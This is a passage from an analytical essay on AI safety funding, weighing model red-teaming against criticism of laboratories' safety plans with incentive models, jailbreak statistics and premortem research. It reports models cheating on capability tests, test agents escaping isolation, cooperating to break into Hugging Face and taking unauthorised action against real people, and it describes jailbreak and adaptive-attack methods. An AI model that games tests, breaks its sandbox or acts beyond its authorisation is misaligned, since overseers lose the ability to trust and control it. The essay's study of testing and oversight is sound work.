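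The players also learn a project's payoff as soon as one of them tries it, whereas a funder of strategy work may never find out. Suppose the players discover the new project's payoff only with some probability. The group's gain from the first exploration is then 3.5 times that probability, which exceeds the cost of 1.1 only if the probability is above about 31%. So the difficulty of scoring strategy work both puts funders off and makes trying such work less valuable, because everyone learns less from the attempt.

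Crowding is harder to judge. The fifty-first person to attack a company's models probably adds little, much as a fourth player in the experiment got nothing from a mountain that three others had taken. The players could see that a mountain was full, but a funder who looks at jailbreak counts may not notice crowding, because the fifty-first tester can report as many jailbreaks as the first, even if most resemble ones the company already knows about. The streetlight effect could therefore persist under more crowding in AI safety than it did in the experiment. This is an inference, which funders could check by asking how many of a new tester's findings were new to the developer.

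### Paying for the half that somebody can count

A different problem arises when the same people do both kinds of work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces it with the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill whatever was on the test.

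Suppose a nonprofit's staff both attack models and criticise safety plans, and their funder can count jailbreaks but can't score criticism. Let t₁ be the staff's effort on attacking models and t₂ their effort on criticising plans. An extra unit of t₁ is worth B₁ to the funder, and an extra unit of t₂ is worth B₂. The funder pays a fixed sum plus a bonus b for each unit of measured results, which equal t₁ plus random error with variance σ². The staff dislike uncertain income, and r is the strength of that dislike.

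Effort also has a cost to the staff. C₁ is the cost of a little more t₁, and C₂ is the cost of a little more t₂. C₁₁ is how fast C₁ rises as t₁ rises, and C₂₂ is how fast C₂ rises as t₂ rises. C₁₂ is how much effort on one job raises the cost of effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the two jobs compete for the same time and energy.

Staff increase each kind of effort until the cost of a little more equals the reward for it. For attacking models, that means C₁ = b. Criticising plans earns no bonus, so C₂ = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay, so staff still do some criticism of plans. The formula below applies only if this assumption is true.

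When the funder raises the bonus, t₁ goes up, which makes criticism more costly to the staff. To bring C₂ back to zero, they cut t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ for each extra unit of t₁. An extra unit of t₁ is therefore worth only B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to the funder. A bonus also makes the staff's income depend partly on luck, and the funder has to compensate them for that. The best bonus balances what the funder gains against the cost of the extra effort and the extra risk:

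b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

If costs are quadratic, C₁₁, C₂₂ and C₁₂ are constants. Let C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5, and suppose criticism is worth twice as much as testing, so that B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2. The numerator is then 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the best bonus is zero. Counting jailbreaks more accurately wouldn't change this, because accuracy affects only the denominator. If the two jobs didn't compete (C₁₂ = 0), the best bonus would be 1/(1 + rσ²), which is always positive.

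Suppose the staff like their work enough to put 2 units of effort into each job without a bonus. The funder then gets 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6. With a bonus of 1, the staff raise t₁ to 3.33 and cut t₂ to 1.33. They work harder overall and find two-thirds more jailbreaks, but the funder still gets 3.33 + 2.67 = 6.

A slightly larger C₁₂ would make the best bonus negative, so the funder would want to discourage some of the testing. But if C₁₂ were negative, the two jobs would help each other, and the best bonus would be higher than if they were unrelated. That could happen in AI safety, because someone who has spent months attacking models probably has a better idea of whether a plan relies too heavily on safeguards. Nobody seems to have measured whether testing mostly helps or mostly crowds out criticism of plans, so even the sign of C₁₂ is uncertain.

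### Who has both jobs?

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work as a remedy. In their model, one worker should take the tasks that are hardest to monitor and another the easiest. The employer can then reward the second worker for results without pulling the first away from the hard-to-monitor tasks.

AI safety already largely separates the two kinds of work. Most people who attack chatbots don't also write about whether laboratories will cooperate, so a bonus for jailbreaks wouldn't take many hours away from strategy. The model fits better where one organisation does both kinds of work, or where a researcher who could do either is choosing what to work on next.

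The same reasoning may apply to grantmakers, who have to divide time and money between projects with countable results and projects without them, and explain those choices to a donor. If countable results impress the donor more, the grantmaker, like the teacher, has a reason to favour them. The reward could be the donor's confidence, a larger budget next year, or a grant report that is easy to write, rather than a cash bonus. Hiring separate people to test models and to criticise plans doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to decide how much each group gets.

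However, the employer in the model knows that the unmeasured job matters and keeps the bonus low for that reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom were trying to explain why so many real contracts have weak incentives or none. They cite Anderson and Schmittlein's finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of independent agents on commission, where individual sales were hard to measure. Funders can make a similar adjustment by giving an organisation general support for several years, which resembles a fixed wage. The model could explain overfunding of model red-teaming only if donors rewarded countable results more than is good for their own aims. It shows why that would be a mistake but gives no evidence that donors are making it.

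### What funders might want from a grant

Some people who follow AI safety funding think funders make this mistake. One participant in an online discussion of evaluations speculated that funders like them because they can point to a finished evaluation as something concrete they did. Theoretical research may produce nothing tangible, and policy work may not change any policy. The same person suggested that AI companies also like evaluations, so a funder who pays for one sees it used and stays on friendly terms with the companies. A commenter in another discussion wrote that safety funding leans heavily towards technical work, probably because success is easier to judge there.

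Both writers hedged these guesses. The first described the exercise as psychoanalysing funders, and neither gave evidence from actual grant decisions. The first compared evaluations with theory and policy work, and the second compared technical work with everything else, so neither guess is directly about the two kinds of red-teaming. Applying either one to red-teaming requires assuming that funders see criticism of a plan as similar to policy work that might change nothing.

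It isn't obvious that ease of measurement would draw funders toward model red-teaming, because they can point to a report critiquing a strategy, or describe a tabletop exercise, as easily as they can point to a test of a model. They can't easily show that the critique made a difference, but the same is true of many evaluations. Measurability would therefore bias funding only if funders, or the people they answer to, treat a number as evidence of impact and a report as mere output.

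Another, more respectable reason to like evaluations is that good measurements might persuade policymakers that a warning sign is real. The person who started the first discussion suggested this but doubted it would work in practice, and also thought companies would build many of the tests without charitable funding. But a grantmaker who believed it would work could fund a lot of testing without caring whether the grants themselves were easy to score.

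Some of the best available evidence about how AI safety funders decide comes from the director of an advocacy group in Washington, who had a grievance against them and published the rejections the group had received from several funders. The letters and emails contained no scores or benchmarks. Open Philanthropy wrote that the group's strengths were an imperfect match for its activities and expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes". Another fund averaged its managers' ratings on a scale from −5 to +5, but had no written rules for choosing a rating. The director wanted funders to publish criteria and award points for meeting them, as many ordinary charitable foundations do.

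If these cases are typical, any preference for measurable work comes from grantmakers' judgement rather than a formal scoring system. The director also complained that funders pay for a lot of academic research on AI governance, even though nobody can tell whether the papers reduce risk. A preference for measurable work doesn't easily explain this, since a funder who wanted proof of impact would presumably avoid such papers, although one who only wanted something to count could count them. The director thought funders supported this work because most grantmakers have research backgrounds and feel comfortable funding research.

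One grantmaker defended the lack of published targets by saying that applicants would game them. If the target were meetings with members of Congress, for example, groups might arrange hundreds of useless meetings with junior staff. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for keeping the bonus low. The director replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until the total roughly matched what it wanted. That may work for meetings, but it is much harder for criticism of a plan, because even experts disagree about which criticism is good. A points system might well create the bias described in the streetlight argument.

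*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* suggests two other explanations for gaps in funding. Very few people can judge conceptual research on its merits, so funders may rely on signals such as credentials. Open Philanthropy's main donor has also ruled out some areas, including governance groups willing to work with the political right. The shortage of judges is hard to separate from measurability, but a donor's veto is a different cause. The review recommends that Open Philanthropy publish the grants its staff would like to make but can't. The list would help settle whether critics of plans go unfunded because the donor vetoes them, because grantmakers don't rate them highly, or because they never apply.

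### Who stays in the field

Ease of measurement could change the field even if no funder preferred measurable work. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on getting an AI system to report what it really knows, even when someone has tampered with the evidence people would use to check it. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress and leaves for other work. Bob studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He produces some toy results that Wentworth considers irrelevant to the main problem. But Bob can show progress, so he carries on and funders keep funding him. After enough rounds of this, most people left in the field are working on easy things.

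Renewing grants on the basis of visible progress could strongly favour model testing. Suppose 100 people start out testing models and 100 start out criticising plans, and funders renew a grant in either group only if its holder made visible progress that year. If 80% of the testers and 40% of the critics do so each year, 51 testers and 6 critics will still have grants after three years. This result doesn't depend on which group does more good.

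Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers avoid the hard problems before any funder gets involved. His example is Carol, who notices that tampering could make some failures undetectable, can't see where to start, and goes back to something easier. She then finds a reason why the easier work is useful, and Wentworth adds that if someone argued her out of that reason, she would soon find another.

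That makes the claim hard to test, because if every defence of a research programme counts as a rationalisation, researchers can't show that they chose it for good reasons. One reader objected that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince capable researchers that their programmes were doomed, and doubted that he could. Wentworth says that he assumes most of the field is looking under the streetlight, and that he isn't trying to persuade people who disagree in this post. He also concedes that the selection argument doesn't rule out the easy problems being the right ones.

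His argument is about technical alignment research and doesn't apply neatly to red-teaming. He wants more hard technical work, which he thinks takes roughly the ability of a physicist with a doctorate. If funders followed his advice and recruited physicists, they wouldn't necessarily get more critics of plans. When Alice gives up on her hard problem, she even moves to technical governance, which is probably closer to strategy red-teaming than her earlier work. His point about the renewal rule does apply, but only if critics really do find it harder to show progress, and Forethought's regrantors, at least, didn't need a score.

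Wentworth's story about laboratories is closer to the subject. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two respected thinkers. One believes alignment is too difficult to be compatible with racing. The other's views can, with some effort, be read as permitting a race, and those views become the company's official position. A strategy red team would be useful here because it would ask whether the executive chose the plan for its merits or its convenience. But measurability plays no part in this story. The executive could have excellent ways of scoring criticism and still not want to hear it, and then making strategy work easier to measure wouldn't help much.

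### Could fixing visible problems make things worse?

The arguments so far imply at most that model red-teaming gets too much money. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, goes further and argues that some safety work may do no good or even cause harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if they can't. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they won't delay a release for illegible ones. Solving a legible problem brings the release forward and so leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. On this argument, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

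Suppose a company won't release its next system until it has fixed a well-known set of jailbreaks, which will take three years. Researchers also need three years to find out whether such a system could hide dangerous abilities during testing, a danger the company's leaders don't appreciate. If a funder pays for extra work on the jailbreaks and the company fixes them in two years, it will release the system a year before the researchers have an answer.

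Dai's argument assumes that leaders wait for the fixes before releasing a system. If competition would make the company release its system on the same date with or without the fixes, then the fixes make the system safer without shortening the time before release. The argument is therefore most worrying for companies that are careful about the dangers they understand, and it hardly applies to companies that ignore danger.

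He also doesn't mention red-teaming, and his distinction between legible and illegible problems doesn't match the one between model and strategy red-teaming. A red team mainly finds problems, and other people fix them. If testers discover that a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching, they have made an illegible problem legible, which Dai considers almost as good as solving it. His objection applies more to routine testing for familiar kinds of harm, which mainly reassures leaders that the system is ready.

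Problems with plans can also be legible or illegible. The danger that rival laboratories won't slow down is hard to measure, but it is already legible because any executive can understand it. Illegible problems are more likely to lie in a plan's technical assumptions, such as the belief that tests would catch a model that was hiding its abilities. A critic follows Dai's recommendation by explaining such a problem clearly to a board, but not by writing a memo that only other specialists can follow. A critic whose suggestions make a weak plan look stronger might even speed up a release.

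Critics of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, said that it mainly improved AI products and so sped up the AI race. By Dai's account, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that working on a legible problem can be a necessary step towards solving a less legible one. Researchers who learn to align today's models gain knowledge and skills that they will need to align much more capable ones. Dai would question how strong that dependence is, and would ask whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

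Someone who defends spending on model red-teaming can make the same reply. Many safety plans assume that tests will reveal danger in time, and a critic can't judge that assumption without knowing how well the tests work. Good strategy red-teaming therefore requires some model red-teaming. But this justifies only the tests that give critics new information about a plan's assumptions, and a laboratory could run thousands more attacks on a chatbot without producing any.

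## What does model red-teaming achieve, and what do its scores miss?

Funders may prefer measurable work without overfunding it, because model red-teaming could be both the easiest safety work to score and the best use of additional money. Whether it is the best use depends on whether further rounds of attacking and fixing models still make them much harder to misuse, and on how much we can trust the scores that suggest they do.

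### Attack, repair, attack again

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for each of two leading systems released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across a range of forbidden requests, in this case requests related to biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes, because the experts could use a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new attack.

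The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but the figure comes from one pair of systems and one of the kinds of misuse that models are most heavily defended against. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, reports that an attack took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

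The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026. So the evidence shows that developers can make attacks slower and harder, which may be enough to stop an amateur, but it doesn't show that they can prevent attacks.

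Safeguards don't seem to improve just because models become more capable. The institute compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097). It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building, testing and deploying them. That supports spending money on safeguards, but not only on red-teaming, since the institute also credits safety training and software that monitors conversations in real time.

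The most detailed before-and-after results come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a filter that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) in an earlier bounty programme, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Further testing of the filter design from that programme revealed weaknesses that arose because one part judged the model's replies without seeing the questions. The engineers built a filter that reads both together, then found ways to reduce the computation it needed.

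Testers attacked each version using eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it works on more than five of the eight. An answer counts only if its score for detail is at least half that of an unprotected model's answer.

| Version of the filter | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
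|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Reads question and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 28 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

The rate fell by 73%, but one success is too few to measure a rate precisely. If the production version were no better than the oldest one, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together give stronger evidence of improvement, since testers found 8 vulnerabilities in them, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Both calculations treat the queries as independent, which they weren't, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty terms partway through.

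A filter can also look safe by refusing everything. Extra refusals don't explain the improvement in Anthropic's production version, which flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the production version means only that no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the questions, and the one high-risk vulnerability seems to meet that definition. Experts working outside the bounty programme also broke the third version completely, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

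OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar cycle on a larger scale. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI's staff reproduce it, try to block it and test again. The company also tracks how well its models resist known prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. On one set of these attacks, the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5. On a harder set, it rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family.

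The first of those scores can't go any higher, so it can't tell OpenAI whether another year of work on that problem would help.

### What would the next dollar buy?

These results measure what large programmes achieved in total. The value of a little more testing probably varies a lot between companies, as a comparison by the nonprofit FAR.AI suggests. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations of publicly documented attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards*, 2026). It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cybersecurity.

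Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost of finding one above $14,200.

Suppose testers make n independent attempts on a model and all fail. If the true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. They need another 1,000 failures to lower that bound to 0.15%, and another 2,000 after that to halve it again. More attacks of the same kind on the two strong models would provide less and less additional reassurance, and would provide none about attacks of a different kind.

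A different kind of attack might well work. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's blog post, OpenAI's system card reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing before launch. OpenAI reportedly blocked the specific attacks it learned about. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreaks, which could mean that the fixes worked or that its basic attacks were weaker than the institute's.

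Testing seems more valuable for the two weak models, but only if their developers act on the results. FAR.AI found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, and the developer would learn very little from one more. FAR.AI says that other companies already defend against these techniques. Where that's true, the weak models need fixes, and another round of attacks is the wrong thing for a donor to fund.

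Attackers can also switch to whichever model is easiest to break. Strengthening the best-defended model's safeguards then does little to reduce misuse, unless that model can do something dangerous that the others can't. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems are still worth having because they delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives everyone else time to prepare. By that argument, testing is most valuable on the newest models, before weaker or less protected ones catch up.

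This work is sometimes limited by access rather than money. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, and access to internal monitoring. A donor can hire more testers but can't buy them that access. Laboratories also have commercial reasons to test their own models, so some donor-funded testing may replace work they would otherwise have paid for.

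### How the counting rule changes the score

Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). After 392 attempts, the chance is 98%.

The calculation assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of working. Suppose instead that 1% of requests always work and the rest never do. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but an attacker who tries each request 100 times succeeds on only 1% of them, instead of 63%. The average can't distinguish these two models, although the first is much more useful to an attacker who can keep retrying.

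Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports tests in which people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but every model failed at least once, so the success rate per model was 100%. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in May 2024 the institute found four chatbots complied in 90–100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attacks five times. If one success in five was enough to count, a 37% chance of success per attempt would have produced the 90% figure.

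Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they refer to the same thing and each measures it accurately. They discuss a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but gave its own method 392 chances at each request and the rival only one. In their own experiment on an older Llama model, they sent each request 50 times without any special attack and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best elaborate method in another study had scored 88%, though the two studies graded the replies differently.

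Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can make two equally safe models look different. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected score is:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models. On the first, the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so checking its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that its errors created the difference.

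By the same formula, scores become less informative as safeguards improve. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 3% of failures as successes. If a developer cuts the true success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only from 3.9% to 3.1%, because nearly all the successes the judge counts are now false positives. A funder could easily conclude from these scores that a very effective repair had achieved almost nothing.

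Test questions can also be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests from a published test and judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A high attack success rate on such a list might just show that a model answers reasonable questions.

They don't think all red-teaming should produce a rate. One example of a failure nobody had imagined can be valuable even if nobody knows how often it happens. The most useful part of model red-teaming may therefore be hard to score too, and a funder who insists on percentages could push testers away from it.

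### When attackers adapt

The low attack success rates that developers report for their own defences may reflect weak attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard benchmark, but more than 95% of the adapted attacks.

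Developers had mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or with generic automated methods and small computing budgets. Performance is easier to measure against a fixed list than in a contest with skilled people, but here the fixed lists gave badly misleading results. The streetlight effect can therefore influence how people red-team models, as well as whether they choose model red-teaming over other work.

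Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether someone could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. Their result is consistent with the AI Security Institute's finding that some systems now take hours to break instead of minutes. But that time can fall quickly when attackers get better tools. In February 2026, the institute published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that once took an expert seven hours to defeat may now take much less work.

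This is a good argument for paying for better testing, but a weak one for paying for more of the routine kind.

### What testers leave unspecified

Some of these problems go back to the field's early public exercises. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six of them in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat and the event at DEF CON. Some organisers looked for specific risks to national security, while others looked for any "harmful" behaviour. No standard existed for reporting results, and organisers published examples of their findings for only three of the six exercises.

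Testers with little time often returned to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and may have left harder risks untested. Feffer and colleagues warn that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". They propose a list of questions for organisers. Before an exercise, organisers should say which version of the model they are testing, against what threat, and how much risk they would accept. During it, they should consider whether the testers have the time and computing power a real attacker would have. Afterwards, someone should be responsible for making repairs and checking that they work.

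The review relied on public information, so the companies may have been more careful in private. OpenAI already answers some of the questions in its 2026 system card. For example, it states that one jailbreak test excludes the safeguards it uses in its products, that the score reflects the worst case, and that readers should treat the results as "directional rather than definitive".

Newer models sometimes cheat on capability tests, a problem the 2024 review doesn't cover. OpenAI reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task an AI system can complete, detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it didn't consider the result robust. In the institute's own hacking tests, the same model tried to cheat in 12% of samples. A model that cheats successfully may look more capable than it is, and one that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Repeating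 the same test doesn't fix either problem.

### Do the findings change what companies do?

When the Open Philanthropy grantmaker said that evaluations create the will to adopt safeguards, they meant evaluations that show what a model can do and how quickly its abilities are growing. If evaluations do persuade people to adopt safeguards, an attack success rate could be worth the cost even if it is a poor measure of safety.

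Anthropic's decision to withhold its model Mythos from the public in April 2026 fits this account. The company feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, and the decision required some evidence about what the model could do. But the AI Security Institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, so their publication can't have caused the decision. The case is better evidence that a developer's testing affects releases than that publicly or charitably funded testing does.

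The release of GPT-5.6 is a more mixed case. OpenAI judged the models highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, and gave Sol safeguards that block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as earlier ones, accepting that they would sometimes interfere with legitimate use. Its tests also showed that Sol refused dangerous biology requests slightly less reliably than GPT-5.5 and was more likely to do things users hadn't asked for. OpenAI released Sol anyway because it considered the rates low and the other safeguards sufficient. That may have been the right decision, but it shows that a bad score doesn't stop a release by itself.

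Test results can also influence people outside the laboratories. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience and treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

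The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that the simulated network had no human defenders and that the institute tested the models without their usual safeguards. The institute still regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It will take longer to learn whether organisations follow the centre's advice, none of which was new, according to its deputy technology chief.

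The argument about willingness to act is weakest for the companies that most need to improve. The attacks that FAR.AI used on Grok and Gemini were already public, and other developers had shown how to stop them. The companies behind those two models hadn't done the same despite this evidence. A public ranking might embarrass them into it, and funders could test this by checking whether the gap narrows in the next round.

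### When the test itself goes wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. The isolation failed, and agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that agents had communicated with one another and cooperated in the attack.

Other testers had similar problems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes one of the institute's own routine evaluations, in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later changed the security of its testing environment.

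Someone who wants more strategy red-teaming could say that the plans for these tests needed a critic. Each plan depended on the assumption that the agents' actions would stay inside the test. A critic could have asked what would happen if that assumption was false, who would notice, and how quickly they could shut the agents down. A score for the agents' performance wouldn't have provided the answers, but working them out in advance would have cost far less than a break-in at another company.

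A defender of model red-teaming could reply that the tests exposed the problem. Before July, a warning about isolation would have been one item on a long list of possible failures, with no indication of which ones deserved expensive precautions. People learned what capable agents would do by running them. If nobody had tested them, the same behaviour might have appeared first in a product with many more users.

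Both accounts are plausible, and the institute's experience suggests that the two kinds of work depend on each other. In April 2026, it described putting an agent inside its own testing environment to see what the agent could learn. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out part of its research history. This model test checked an assumption in the institute's plan and produced a clear warning, but the institute still had to report an incident later that year. Criticism before a test helps only if someone has the authority to delay the test until the problem is fixed.

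## Does organised criticism of plans improve decisions in other fields?

Psychologists and management researchers have tested organised criticism on business cases, lawsuits, torpedoes and spy puzzles, where somebody could judge the result. Nobody can yet check a critic's claims about how rival AI laboratories would behave in a crisis. Some of the experiments count the objections people raise, others measure how confident people remain in the plan, and a few test whether people make better decisions. Only better decisions would justify paying for strategy red-teaming, since a plan can attract many objections and lose its supporters without improving.

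### More objections

In a premortem, a leader asks a team to imagine that its plan has already failed. Each person privately writes down every cause they can think of, then the group shares the causes in turn and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* contrasts this with an ordinary critique, in which people say what might go wrong rather than explain a failure they assume has happened. A laboratory whose safety plan depends on rivals slowing down could ask its staff to imagine that the slowdown collapsed within a month and explain why.

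The usual evidence for premortems is an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein wrongly described the result as a 30% increase in people's ability to identify reasons correctly, as Collins points out in *The premortem*. If a laboratory's staff list 13 objections to a plan instead of 10, the extra three could include the flaw that would make the plan fail, or just reword the first ten.

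A later experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) did assess quality. By Collins's account, the researchers divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Some teams did a premortem and others brainstormed. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting the problems its planners had missed.

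This study comes about as close to ground truth as premortem research gets, because the experimenters knew what had gone wrong. But the 101 participants made up only 17 to 25 teams, and all the teams worked on the same torpedo.

People who use premortems at work generally like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from the Savannah River nuclear site and credited them with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks. An article published by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes a red team that reviewed a couple of dozen US military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007. The team and its sponsors learned something new from every premortem. Neither account shows that the projects or strategies turned out better.

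A premortem could help by giving people permission to say what they already know. In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

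Teams don't always act on criticism, though. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams at the start of year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their games might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent those failures. One of the main worries was that the designs were too complicated, yet few teams simplified them. They may have had good reasons, but an AI company could similarly record an objection to its schedule and add a small precaution without changing the schedule.

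### Less confidence

Premortems fairly reliably make people less sure of a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons, did. When the students went on to think of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

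*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar result when it tested 53 students' confidence in a plan for handling a university security breach. Confidence fell more among students who imagined failure than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The effect was large (d = 0.81, or about four-fifths of a standard deviation). In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals lost about the same amount of confidence, although a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

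Nobody carried out these plans, so the experiments can't show whether the students who lost confidence became more accurate. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) did measure accuracy, though for a related exercise. The researchers asked 481 American lawyers with cases due for trial to state the least they would count as a win and their probability of getting it. The lawyers put their chances at 64% on average, but only 57% of them had reached their goals when the cases ended.

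The researchers had asked 212 of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability, while the other 269 gave a probability without being asked to do this first. Both groups' estimates averaged 64.3%, and listing reasons didn't make them more accurate. This wasn't quite a premortem, since the lawyers considered failure as a possibility and didn't imagine that it had already happened. Eighteen of the 212 wouldn't give a single reason. But other research also casts doubt on the benefits of listing reasons. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, failed to reproduce an earlier finding that students overcame overconfidence about an exam by listing reasons they might do badly.

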